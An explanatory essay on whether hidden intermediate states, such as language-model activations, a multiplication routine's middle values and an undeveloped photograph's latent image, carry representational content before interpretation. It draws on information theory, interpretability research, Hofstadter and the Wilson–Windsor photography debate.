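# Whether hidden intermediate states in machines have representational content before they are interpreted

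## The question and the terms it needs

A representation is a state of a system that stands for something else, as a line on a map stands for a road. Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the notion to explain how brains guide behaviour, and researchers who study artificial neural networks now use it too. It is hard to apply to machines that turn readable input into readable output through intermediate states that nobody can read. Do those intermediate states already represent anything? On one view they do, and the later steps only make their content readable. On rival views the content arises later, when the state is transformed, when the rest of the machine uses it, or when somebody interprets it.

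### A worked example

Arithmetic is enough to raise the question. Take 12 × 13. Write 12 as 2 + x and 13 as 3 + x, where x stands for ten. The product then has the form a + bx + cx², and any three of its values fix a, b and c. So pick three values of x that make the sums easy, and multiply the two factors at each:

| x | 2 + x | 3 + x | product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
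| −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The last column, 6, 12, 2, is the middle of the calculation. The remaining step is interpolation, which means finding the one expression of the form a + bx + cx² that takes those values. The value at 0 is a, so a = 6. Half the difference between the values at 1 and −1 is b, which gives 5. Half their sum, less a, is c, which gives 1. Put ten back in for x and the result is 6 + 50 + 100 = 156. (Programs that multiply very large whole numbers use a longer version of this routine, because it saves multiplications.)

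Does "6, 12, 2" represent 156 before anyone has interpolated? The three numbers determine the answer, provided one knows which values of x they belong to and that x is ten, and the last step doesn't use the original factors, 12 and 13. But somebody who found the three numbers on a scrap of paper would have no reason to think of 156. The numbers also have another good reading, as the products of three pairs of small numbers.

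### Hidden states, vehicles and contents

An artificial neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones before. A language model takes in words and puts out words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that in between, the company's own model, Claude, produces long lists of numbers called activations. The list at a given point in the network is a hidden state. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes this in general terms by dividing the system into an upstream part, which turns an input s into a list of numbers h(s), and a downstream part, which turns h(s) into the output. In the multiplication example, h(s) is (6, 12, 2) and the downstream part is the interpolation.

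Machine-learning researchers often call any such list a "representation", a usage that would answer the question by definition. Harding distinguishes this usage from the narrower one in the philosophy of cognitive science, as do Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. In the narrower sense, a representation is a component whose function is to encode information about something and thereby help produce suitable behaviour. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It classes hidden activations as statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data, and separates them from states that a system handles in a way that depends on what they are about.

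A representation in the narrower sense has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that does the representing, such as the ink on the map or the list of activations. The content is what the vehicle represents, and it determines when the vehicle is correct. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks, blur the two when they talk about "features". *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects passages from two well-known papers in which "feature" sometimes means a part of the network and sometimes a dog's snout. Distinguishing vehicle from content leaves two research problems, one about what a network represents and one about which of its parts do the representing.

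*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (August 2026) illustrates the distinction. The researchers took an activation pattern from one language model, Qwen2, and inserted it into another, Phi-3. Compared with a control, this shifted Phi-3's output towards the neighbourhood of the original input. Yet when Phi-3 wrote freely, its text diverged in content from the source. The researchers therefore claim to have moved a vehicle but make no claim about its meaning.

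A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the facts. Suppose a slip in the multiplication puts 14 where 12 should be. Interpolation then gives 6, 6 and 2, and the answer is 266. If the three numbers represent the product of 12 and 13, the faulty triple misrepresents that product as soon as the slip occurs. If they represent only three small products, the 14 misrepresents 3 × 4, and nothing yet misrepresents 12 × 13. If they represent nothing, the triple 6, 14, 2 is no less correct than any other, and the first error is the answer, 266.

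Many philosophers are unwilling to equate representing something with carrying information about it, as smoke does about fire, because a representation can be false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which leaves no room for false representation. Looser notions of information do leave room. Harding makes the possibility of misrepresentation one of three criteria for representation, along with information and use, on the ground that representations should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own.

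### Probes and interventions

Researchers have two main ways of examining a hidden state. The first is to use a probe, a small decoder that predicts some property of the input from the hidden state alone, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. They train the probe on many correctly labeled hidden states, then test it on new ones. Harding counts a probe as successful when its average error on the new states falls below a set threshold.

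A probe that predicts a property Z well from hidden states h shows that h carries information about Z. The amount of information is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows h. A probe's expected error, measured by cross-entropy, cannot fall below H(Z | h), so a low error sets a minimum on the information present. A high error does not show that the information is absent, since a different probe might have done better. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) cautions that it is less obvious what else follows from a good score.

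The multiplication shows why, because the product of any two two-digit numbers treated this way equals 55 times the value at 1, plus 45 times the value at −1, minus 99 times the value at 0 (here, 660 + 90 − 594 = 156). So even a linear probe, which can only form weighted sums, would recover the product exactly from the middle state, although no weighted sum of the original factors gives it. The probe would succeed just as well if the routine always stopped before its last step.

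Probe results can still differ between machines. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?* compares two language models. One was trained with a method that gradually removes the written intermediate steps, and it learned to multiply. The other had standard training and did not learn. Researchers could decode running sums from the first model's hidden states but not from the second's.

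An intervention goes further than a probe because it changes the machine. The experimenter sets a hidden state to a chosen value and observes what happens downstream. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define the basic kind as using a constant to replace the mechanism that normally produces a value. Their example is a circuit that receives two shapes and two faces. One internal switch is 1 if the shapes match, another is 1 if the faces have the same expression, and the output is 1 if the two switches agree. If the shapes match and both faces smile, the output should be 1, but forcing the face switch to 0 makes it 0. Geiger and colleagues take this as a simple, clear case of misrepresentation, because the switch normally varies with sameness of expression, the circuit relies on it for that, and here it has the value that normally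 goes with different expressions.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did something comparable inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found a group of internal components that seemed to stand for Texas, and they used a parallel question about Oakland to find a group for California. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California group, the model answered the same Dallas question with "Sacramento". This is much better evidence about content than just disrupting the output, because "Sacramento" is the answer we would expect if the components stood for those states. However, the example is a selected success, and the team's method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for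 Dallas, they think a direct shortcut operates alongside the two-step route through Texas.

### Three questions and two senses of "interpretation"

People who ask whether a hidden state "means anything" may be asking whether it has content, whether anyone can tell what the content is, or whether the machine uses the state. The answers can differ. Anthropic describes activations as encoding Claude's thoughts and, a few lines later, as something its researchers cannot easily decode. Both statements can be true, because a state can have content that is hard for researchers to read. Neuroscientists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and that the frog uses this response to snap at prey, but they still disagree about whether the content is more like "frog food" or "small moving objects".

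Probes mainly provide evidence about what an outsider can extract from a hidden state, and interventions about what the machine does with it. Using either to decide whether the state has content requires a theory of what content is, and most of the disagreement is about that theory.

"Interpretation" is ambiguous in a related way. In the ordinary sense, an engineer interprets the numbers 6, 12, 2 by taking them to mean that somebody is multiplying 12 by 13. In a second sense, the interpolation routine "interprets" the numbers by processing them in one way and not another. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses the second sense when it says that the function of a representation depends partly on the downstream subsystems that "consume, interpret, and use it".

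The claim that hidden states have no content before interpretation has different consequences depending on what does the interpreting. If observers do, the claim implies that a network running unattended has no contentful states. If the system's own processing does, the next layer interprets each state a moment later, so the claim gives little reason to doubt that hidden states have content.

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) ask who the user of a state is. It may be another part of the same system, the system as a whole, or an outsider such as a scientist. By "user" they mean only the process or entity that receives the state as input and performs the task in question, so the word does not presuppose a little reader inside the machine. An outsider trying to explain a brain usually wants to know what the state does for the brain, but outsiders can also use a state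 for their own purposes. For example, a security system might use someone's brain waves only to identify them at login. The recording then represents the person's identity, regardless of what the activity represented in the brain.

### Four aspects of use

Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, also offer the most useful scheme for sorting claims about representation. They distinguish four things that may be true of an internal state.

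It may carry information, which means that it varies systematically with something else. Over many multiplications the middle triple varies with the product, so it passes. (A single triple, taken alone, does not vary with anything. Harding makes the same point about single activation vectors, which are informative only relative to some way of decoding the whole set.)

Whether the information is useful depends on the system's goals. A rat looking for the way through a maze doesn't need to know the texture of the walls, but a rat trying to climb out does. The triple's information about the product is useful to a machine whose task is to multiply.

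Whether the state is in a usable format depends on who or what has to decode it. The signal leaving the retina carries information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process it through several more stages before a simple decoder could identify the object. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which on this view represents its original contents only for those who have the key and can use it. The triple is in a usable format for an interpolation routine, but not for a person scanning the page for "156".

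Lastly, the system may actually use the state, so that the state affects what happens next. If the machine shuts down after computing the three small products, it never uses the triple, even though the triple is informative, useful and usable.

From these aspects Baker and colleagues build three levels at which researchers apply the word "representation": to states that carry information, to states that are useful or usable, and to states that the system uses. They insist that no level is better than another, since each serves different research. They also polled visitors to their poster at a neuroscience conference in 2024. Some said they think about representation at a higher level than they publish at, and none said the reverse. The sample was small and informal, but it suggests that authors in this literature may have use in mind when their evidence shows only that information is present.

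### The candidate answers

The main positions on the middle state, with what each implies for 6, 12, 2, are these:

- A state already has whatever content a suitable transformation would bring out, as people say that a record contains its music (a jukebox button is a harder case), so the triple represents 156. This is the latent-information account.
- A state has content once a decoder of some stated, limited kind can extract it, so the answer depends on which decoders count.
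- A state gets its content from its consumers, the later parts of the same system whose working depends on it, so the triple represents whatever the interpolation step needs it to stand for.
- A state gets its content from the history of selection, learning or successful use that gave it its job, so one would have to ask how the routine came about.
- A state has the content of the variable whose role it plays in an algorithm that the machine carries out, so the triple represents what that algorithm assigns to its middle step.
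- A state has no content until an interpreter takes it to mean something, so the triple represents nothing until someone reads it.
- "Representation" covers several notions, each suited to its own kind of research, so the triple represents 156 in some senses and not in others.

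## Whether a state already contains what a machine can extract from it

A record player reproduces a sonata that is already in the record's groove. The latent-information account holds that, in the same way, what a machine extracts from a hidden state was already there. To turn this view into a theory, a defender has to explain, without mentioning anything that reads the state, what it is for a state to carry information.

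### Information as dependence

The usual starting point is statistical dependence, in which the state of one thing changes the probabilities for another. Suppose someone throws a fair die in a closed room, and a lamp in the corridor lights up whenever the number is even. Before anyone looks at the lamp, six results are equally likely, an uncertainty of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). Seeing the lamp, whether on or off, leaves three possible results, an uncertainty of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The mutual information between die and lamp is the difference, 1 bit.

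The mutual information drops to about 0.53 bits if the lamp gives the wrong signal one time in ten, and to zero if it is wrong half the time. The calculation uses only the probabilities of throws and lamp states, so the result is the same whether or not anyone is in the corridor.

Mutual information is an average over all the throws, however, and it measures how much information there is without specifying which. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, remarks that there is no meaningful average of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. His 1981 book had offered a definition for the single case. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

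P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows, if there is a receiver and it knows anything. The reliable lamp, when lit, carries the information that the number is even. It also carries the information that the number is not a three, since one fact comes nested in the other. For somebody who already knows that the throw was neither a two nor a four, it carries the information that the throw was a six.

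Dretske adds that the connection must be lawful. If your phone rings whenever mine does only by coincidence, neither ring carries information about who is calling the other phone. If the connection is lawful, the information is there "whether or not anyone appreciates this fact or knows how to extract it". Many cognitive scientists held the opposite view, that minds impose information on otherwise meaningless events. Dretske objected that they assume interpretation when they need to explain how some physical systems come to interpret anything.

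The main reason to require a probability of exactly 1 is what Dretske calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. Any lower threshold can violate this principle. Suppose the threshold is 0.9. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, both links meet the threshold, but C may make A only about 0.83 probable and so fail to carry the information that A.

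The neatest argument for the latent-information account uses the xerox principle. If a hidden state determines the output, and the output carries the information that the product is 156, then the hidden state already carried that information.

Because Dretske requires a probability of 1, the unreliable lamp never carries the information that a throw is even. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, thinks this requirement is a mistake, but not one that undermines the general plan. Dretske defends it by arguing that we always hold some conditions fixed when we ask what information a signal carries. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, for example, but we set that possibility aside, and given the conditions we hold fixed, the probability is 1. He admits that the choice of conditions is partly pragmatic. This matters here because a hidden state determines the output only if we hold the rest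 of the machine fixed, and whether we may do so is a large part of the dispute.

Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, defends a version that doesn't need certainty. The content of an event is the complete list of changes it makes to the probabilities of other events, each measured as log(P(e₂ | e₁) / P(e₂)). When the unreliable lamp is on, its content includes an entry of about +0.85 bits for each even number and about −2.32 bits for each odd number. Isaac holds that such content exists in nature because the correlations do, whether or not any organism detects or uses them.

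### Meaning without a reader

The same point seems to hold for meaning in the ordinary sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, Luciano Floridi describes genetic neutrality, the thesis that data can have a semantics independently of any "informee", or recipient. Before the Rosetta Stone was discovered, nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs, but scholars already rightly regarded them as information. The Stone made their meaning accessible without changing it.

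This is persuasive, but hieroglyphs had writers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes meaning without a reader from the stronger thesis, which it attributes to Dretske, that data can have a semantics without an intelligent producer either. Its standard example is tree rings, which can be used to estimate a tree's age. A network's hidden states are more like tree rings than hieroglyphs, since nobody chose them to mean anything. But according to the same entry, information of this kind may involve no semantics at all, since a sunflower can exploit a correlation without any meaning being involved. The hieroglyphs therefore show that a reader isn't necessary when a writer has already supplied the meaning, which is less than the latent-information account needs.

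### Records, jukeboxes and DNA

The fullest discussion of whether decoding reveals meaning or creates it is in chapter VI of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, machines and formal systems. Hofstadter wants to defend the view that at least some messages have meaning in themselves. He calls a record an information-bearer and a record player an information-revealer. The player works because the grooves and the sounds have matching structures, and it physically converts one into the other.

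A jukebox also turns a small input into music. Someone presses A-5 and a song comes out, but no one would say that the two buttons contained the song, because they only trigger it. Hofstadter gives four reasons for treating the record differently. The music doesn't seem to be hidden inside the player. One can match stretches of groove with stretches of sound as finely as one likes. Other records produce other sounds on the same player. Finally, the record and player are easy to separate, so it is clear which is which.

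Hofstadter treats DNA as a disputed case. Oswald Avery's experiments in the 1940s showed that altering an organism's DNA alters what its descendants inherit, while altering its other molecules does not, which suggests that the DNA contains the plan of the organism. But the cell needs chemical machinery far more complicated than the DNA to carry out the plan, and the DNA relies on much of that chemistry without coding for it. Parts of the DNA also don't correspond in any simple way to parts of the body. Hofstadter calls the correspondence between a record's groove and its music "prosaic" and the one between DNA and body "exotic", because nobody could point to the piece of DNA that accounts for the shape of a nose. Stretches of DNA trigger reactions that trigger further reactions, and some of these build more of the machinery that reads DNA.

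At least two of the four reasons, part-by-part matching and easy separation, therefore apply poorly to DNA. One side concludes that DNA is an intricate set of triggers, meaningless without the right chemistry. The other side replies that a clever enough finder could work out from the molecule what chemistry it needs, so the whole message is in the molecule, if only implicitly.

To decide between them, Hofstadter imagines launching a record of a Bach violin sonata out of the solar system. Aliens who find it have to recover three layers of message. The frame message is that the disc is a message, which they might infer from its odd regularity. The outer message is how to decode it. The inner message is what the sender meant to convey, here the music and its emotional effect. The outer message can't be put into words for them, just as it is useless to write "this is in Japanese" in Japanese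 on a note in a bottle, because the finder must already recognise the script to read it.

How much of its own context a message can restore depends on its length and pattern. Hofstadter compares a metal plaque bearing two dots, one above the other, with a plaque bearing nine rows of 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 dots. Someone who knows the rule (each number is the sum of the two before it) can generate the longer series from the two dots, but a stranger can discover the rule only from the long plaque. A single hidden state is like the two dots. Researchers can learn more because they have very many states and know which inputs produced them.

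If every message needs a finder who already has the means to decode it, a message may only trigger what its reader already contains, as a button does on a jukebox. Hofstadter calls this the jukebox theory of meaning. He answers that brains are physical objects which run without instructions for how to run, so there is no endless regress in which each message needs another to explain how to read it. Human brains also respond in much the same way to the same triggers. If one group of scholars had failed to decipher an ancient text, another would have succeeded later and with the same result. He concludes that meaning belongs to an object to the extent that the object "acts upon intelligence in a predictable way".

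He compares meaning with mass. An object's mass stays the same when a different gravitational field changes its weight, so we count mass as the object's own property. Similarly, if intelligent beings everywhere got the same message from the record, we could count the meaning as the record's own. He recognizes that this criterion would be circular, and so empty, if "intelligent" just meant "gets the same meaning out of things as we do", and in 1979 he had no independent definition to offer.

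Hofstadter accepts that if jukeboxes were natural objects, as common as galaxies, and A-5 triggered the same song in all of them, we would probably be justified in calling that song the inherent meaning of "A-5". But the song would still be inside the jukeboxes. The criterion therefore allows a state to have a meaning that its decoders supply in full, provided they all supply the same one. That is a respectable view of meaning, but it is very different from the idea that the record contains the music and the player only lets it out.

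### The argument, premise by premise

The case for the latent-information account comes down to a short argument:

1. What comes out of the decoder depends on the state that goes in.
2. The decoder adds no content of its own.
3. So the content was in the state before the decoder got to work.

The evidence of dependence is now very strong for language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in models of the standard design, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, even if only the last token's state is compared (a token is a word or piece of a word). Two given prompts can produce the same state only at exceptional settings of the model's parameters. A random starting point has zero probability of being one of these settings, and ordinary training never moves the model onto one. The paper also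 reports a search of 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, which found no two with the same state in any model tested.

Nikolaou and colleagues then recovered the prompts. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so their program tries candidates for the first token, runs the model on each, and keeps the one that reproduces the observed state. It then does the same for each later token. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, given to the small language model GPT-2, it got every token right, in 28 seconds on average. The program needs the states at all positions. Recovery from the last one alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. They call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and conclude that any service storing them should treat them as the user's own text for data-protection purposes. *Recovering Input Text from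 Hidden States* (2026) also concludes that, for GPT-2, recovery has one correct answer and the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently.

The proof also covers models with random parameters, before any training. Such a model can't answer a question or finish a sentence, but its hidden states still determine the prompt. The proof therefore supports the latent-information account less than it seems to, because hidden states that determine the prompt don't show that a network has learned to represent anything. A jukebox also meets the first premise, since the song it plays depends on the button pressed.

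The argument then depends on the claim that the decoder adds nothing. In one sense this is a theorem, because if a decoder works from the state alone, its output can't have more mutual information with the original source than the state had. But the theorem also applies to a jukebox with 200 equally popular songs. Pressing a button selects one of the 200, which takes about 7.6 bits, and the song that plays carries the same 7.6 bits about the customer's choice. A three-minute song in CD format takes up about 250 million bits, so the machine has supplied practically all of the music. Mutual information doesn't measure that contribution, because with the 200 songs fixed in advance, the button determines the song as completely as the groove of a record would.

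The third of Hofstadter's reasons seems the most important because the difference shows up with inputs that the decoder's builder didn't foresee. A record player can play music written after it left the factory, while a jukebox can only play what somebody has put in it. This suggests a practical test of the second premise, which is to give the decoder states whose content it could not have guessed or stored and check whether it still decodes them correctly.

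The prompt-recovery program extracts prompts that the hidden states already contain. A tenth of the prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues used were random strings of tokens, and the program recovered those as accurately as the sentences, so it can't have been filling in plausible English. It needs a copy of the model, but the copy doesn't bias it towards any particular prompt.

A decoder for ancient scrolls passes the test for a different reason. The eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD carbonised a library of papyrus rolls at Herculaneum, and researchers now read some of them from X-ray scans without unrolling them. *EduceLab-Scrolls* (2023) describes a program that classifies each small spot in the scan as ink or not ink. The program has no information about alphabets or handwriting and cannot recognise a letter, so when Greek letters appear in the plotted spots, it can't have put them there. The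 Vesuvius Challenge, a prize competition for this work, lists PHerc. 1667 as the first roll to be read from end to end. But the program produces only letter shapes. A scholar who knows Greek has to read them as philosophy, which raises the same question as the hieroglyphs about whether the reader adds anything.

Some decoders for hidden states fail. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined methods that feed one language model's activations to a second model, which then answers questions about them in words. On six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses, the better of two methods averaged 64 per cent with Llama 3, the same as when that model saw only the original text and no activations. With another model, Ministral, the text alone did better, by 68 per cent to 61. When the researchers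 arranged for the second model to know things that the first did not, it tended to answer from its own knowledge, even though its answers sounded like reports on the first model's hidden state.

So the second premise is true of some decoders and false of others, and the quality of the output is a poor guide to which. Even where it is true, the argument shows only that the state carried the information in the sense that it depended on what the information is about. A record's groove carries information about the music, but also about the cutting machine, the microphone and the size of the studio, and a suitable device could extract any of these without adding anything. If "content" means something narrower, which picks out the music and determines when the record is right or wrong, the argument needs a further premise. The two standard objections are both about what that premise would have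 to supply.

### Dependence runs in both directions

Smoke and fire depend statistically on each other. Mutual information is symmetrical, so the die carries 1 bit about the lamp, just as the lamp carries 1 bit about the die. Baker and colleagues point out that if dependence were enough for representation, causes and effects would represent each other, and green leaves would represent past sunshine. They also note that a single cell in the visual cortex would represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture at once, since it correlates with all three.

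Dretske's definition isn't symmetrical, because certainty can hold in only one direction. If the die shows a three, the lamp is certainly off, but if the lamp is off, a three is only one of three possibilities. For machines, the definition guarantees information in the wrong direction. The input to a deterministic network fixes the hidden state with certainty, so a typed sentence carries full information about the activations it will cause, but few people would say that it represents them.

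Isaac has two replies. First, he takes an event's content to be a list of changes in probability. Such a list isn't an event and doesn't itself mean anything, so signs differ in kind from their contents, as they should. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because fire's content still includes a raised probability of smoke. His second reply accepts that fire has this content. He says the world is full of information, and only the organisms that use it sort events into signs and things signified. We usually infer fire from smoke, but someone who sees flames through the window of a fire door may take them as a sign of smoke and cover their face before opening the door.

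I think the second reply is a good defence of a theory of information and a weak one of a theory of representation.

If users do the sorting, then users supply what makes smoke a sign of fire rather than just a correlate of it. Applied to a hidden state, the reply allows that the state contains information before anything reads it, but doesn't settle whether the state stands for the prompt or the prompt for the state.

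### Dependence leaves no room for error

Baker and colleagues describe two people, one with normal vision and one wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first the wearer makes mistakes, such as reaching to the left for something on the right. The natural explanation is that the wearer's visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet its internal states carry just as much information about the positions of objects as the other person's do. The same is true of the die and lamp. If an electrician swaps the wires so that the lamp lights for odd numbers, the mutual information is still exactly 1 bit, even though anyone who relies on the lamp will now be wrong every time.

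On Dretske's account, information can't be false, so he explains error by a state's role in carrying information. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use it to carry that information, and it still means water when a careless mapmaker prints it over dry land. Brain states acquire a similar role through learning. A child who has learned to recognise birds and says "bird" on seeing an aeroplane has activated a structure that developed to carry information about birds, and so misrepresents the aeroplane. This explains error well, but it relies on the role and the training that established it. Although Dretske argued that information exists without a receiver, he did not think that information alone gives a state content that can be false.

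Isaac tries to stay closer to dependence. Damp grass may smoulder and smoke without fire, but on his account the smoke is not in error, because it conveys only that fire has become more probable, which is true. He treats deceptive signals similarly. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. The flash raises the probability of both a mate and a predator, so the philosopher Brian Skyrms, whose theory of signals Isaac builds on, calls it a half-truth. Isaac suggests that real error becomes possible when the probabilities change, so that a signal's content reflects correlations that no longer hold.

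The prism glasses fit this suggestion rather well. Before the wearer put them on, a certain visual state occurred when objects were on the left. Now it occurs when objects are on the right, so the state is wrong if it keeps its old content. But the new correlation is as perfect as the old one, and the statistics don't explain why the state should keep its old content for the first few minutes instead of taking on the new one at once. The obvious explanation is that the wearer's arm still moves according to the old correlation. That is a fact about how the rest of the system uses the state, and rival accounts rely on use to allow for error. Isaac leaves a full treatment of changing probabilities to future work.

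## The undeveloped photograph as a test case

Since Louis Daguerre's process became public in 1839, people have said that a photograph is already on the plate before development makes it visible. They call it the latent image. The philosophers Dawn Wilson and Mark Windsor disagree about whether this image exists. The undeveloped photograph is a useful test of the latent-information account because chemists know fairly well what the hidden state consists of and what development does to it.

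### Exposure and development

Black-and-white film is coated with tiny crystals of silver compounds called silver halides. When enough light strikes a crystal, a few of its silver ions turn into atoms of metallic silver and form a cluster far too small to see. A solution called developer then converts the crystals into black silver, working much faster on those that already have a cluster. Given enough time, it would blacken all of them, so the photographer has to stop it. Another chemical then removes the remaining crystals so the film no longer reacts to light.

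This produces a negative, which is dark where the scene was bright. To make a print, the photographer shines light through the negative onto photographic paper, then develops the paper.

In *Invisible Images and Indeterminacy* (2021), Wilson classifies theories of photography by when the image begins to exist on each account. On a single-stage account, the image exists as soon as the exposure ends, and development only makes it visible. On a multi-stage account, which Wilson defends, the exposure leaves a photographic register, meaning stored information about how much light arrived where. The register is not an image, but a further process, called rendering, uses it to make one and determines some of the image's visible features.

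The labels can mislead, since everyone agrees that photography takes many steps. Wilson (2022) explains in *Reflecting, Registering, Recording and Representing* that the disagreement is about which step brings the image into existence. Both sides also agree that photographs depend on the scene. A photograph of a lemon on a plate would have shown a bare plate if someone had taken the lemon away first.

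### Is there anything to uncover?

Wilson accepts that some latent images are real. Some children's painting books have white pages on which a coloured picture appears when the child brushes on water, and some mugs show a picture when they are hot. Her argument that film is different runs as follows:

1. A latent image, in the sense that the single-stage account needs, is one and the same image before and after it becomes visible.
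2. The book and the mug meet this condition because a picture with visible features already exists beneath a layer that hides it.
3. Exposed film has no visible features for anything to hide. (The lens does throw a visible picture onto the film, but that picture consists of light, and the film doesn't keep it.)
4. So exposed film carries no latent image in this sense.

Wilson holds that a photograph needs a transformation but not a viewer, so an image can be "visible" when nobody is looking at it. An instant camera, for example, develops its own print beneath an opaque layer, and on her view the finished photograph exists before anyone peels the layer off.

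A defender of the latent image might compare film with invisible ink, which has no visible features at first. A message written in dissolved baking soda turns black under grape juice and red under a mixture of turmeric and alcohol. The same message was on the paper all along if only the words matter. But if the colour matters too, the dried ink gives us no reason to choose black over red, and Wilson says we might as well speak of a latent black message and a latent red one on the same sheet.

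Wilson gives the example of a self-portrait by the artist Vincent Duault, who exposed a sheet of photographic paper in a darkroom and then painted developer onto it with his fingers. The picture has blank areas, and contour lines where he applied the developer in layers. The same sheet would have produced an ordinary portrait in a bath of developer. Wilson concludes that the sheet held neither picture before it was developed.

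Windsor, in *Photographic Registers are Latent Images* (2023), objects that this standard is too strict. We can say that somebody has a latent psychological condition even if it could show itself in several ways. The painting books don't meet the standard either, since the picture varies with how much water the child uses and where, and coloured water changes its colours. Wilson can't dismiss coloured water as a misuse of the book and still rely on Duault's fingers.

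Wilson replies that she took the standard from others, who had claimed that a single image persists on film from exposure to print. That is a fair account of some of these people's views. A French newspaper of 1839, for example, called the images on undeveloped plates "set-down for ever". But her argument then refutes only people who make this strong claim, and Windsor defends a weaker one.

### One exposure, many photographs

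The weaker claim is that the latent image is definite in some respects and indefinite in others. Ordinary pictures are like this. A charcoal sketch may show that a lemon is lighter than its plate and leave its colour open. Wilson anticipated this defence and offered a second argument:

1. One exposure could yield many different images, depending on how someone develops it.
2. A latent image compatible with all of them is determinate only in the features they would all share.
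3. They would not all share the same tonal contrast (roughly, how far apart the dark and light tones are), and differences in contrast also affect sharpness and detail.
4. So the latent image is indeterminate in tonal contrast, and carries no information about the contrast of the scene.
5. But the tonal contrast of many photographs does depend on the scene.
6. So a latent image can't be what connects photographs with scenes.

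Her example is a figure standing in deep shadow. The film shows a patch of uniform darkness when developed one way, but the same exposure shows the figure when developed another way, perhaps by leaving the film still in the fluid instead of agitating it.

Windsor answers that determinacy comes in degrees. A latent image might encode an object as red, while the exact shade, such as scarlet, crimson or vermilion, depends on the processing. Similarly, a photograph taken in bright sun has more areas of solid black and solid white than one taken of the same scene under cloud. Later processing cannot recover detail in those areas, so the exposure has already partly settled the contrast.

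He also argues that step 2 leads to absurdity. One print could be so dark that only the highlights show, and another so pale that only the shadows do. The two prints may have no recognisable feature in common. By Wilson's measure, the latent image would then be indeterminate in every recognisable feature of the scene, although both prints get their features from that image.

This objection is even stronger than Windsor makes it. Photographers usually make such pairs of prints from a developed negative, which everyone would agree is an image. If only features common to all possible prints counted, the negative would also be indeterminate in every respect, but you can see that it isn't by holding it up to the light.

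The mistake in Wilson's argument is easier to see with numbers. Over the middle range of exposures, film roughly obeys the formula

D = γ(log E − log i),

where D is the density, or darkness, of a patch of developed film, E is the light the patch received, i is a constant of the film, and γ is a number that increases with development time. The difference in density between two patches is therefore γ times the logarithm of the ratio between their exposures. Suppose that one patch receives eight times as much light as the other in sunshine, but only twice as much under cloud:

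| Difference in density | Short development (γ = 0.6) | Longer development (γ = 1.0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunshine (8 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Cloud (2 to 1) | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The sunny exposure's contrast differs between the two developments, but under either one it is three times the cloudy exposure's contrast. So step 4 doesn't follow. A quantity can depend on both the film and the development, so showing that it changes with the development doesn't show that the film contributed nothing.

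### Separating the state from the transformation

The table also suggests a general test for hidden states. Changing the state while keeping the transformation fixed shows what the state contributes to a feature of the result, and doing the reverse shows what the transformation contributes.

Whether there is a lemon on the plate depends on the exposure, and ordinary changes in development won't add or remove one. The contour lines in Duault's portrait depend on how he applied the developer, and he could have painted similar lines over a different exposure. Contrast depends on both the exposure and the development.

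Windsor's rule is that any feature not due to development must be due to the latent image. The rule works for the lemon but helps less with the figure in the shadow, which appears only if the film registered some light from it and the development was suitable. Since the figure depends on both, it makes little sense to ask which one it is due to, but we can sensibly ask why it shows in one print and not in another. The difference is due to the processing if both prints came from the same exposure, and to the film if they came from different exposures processed identically.

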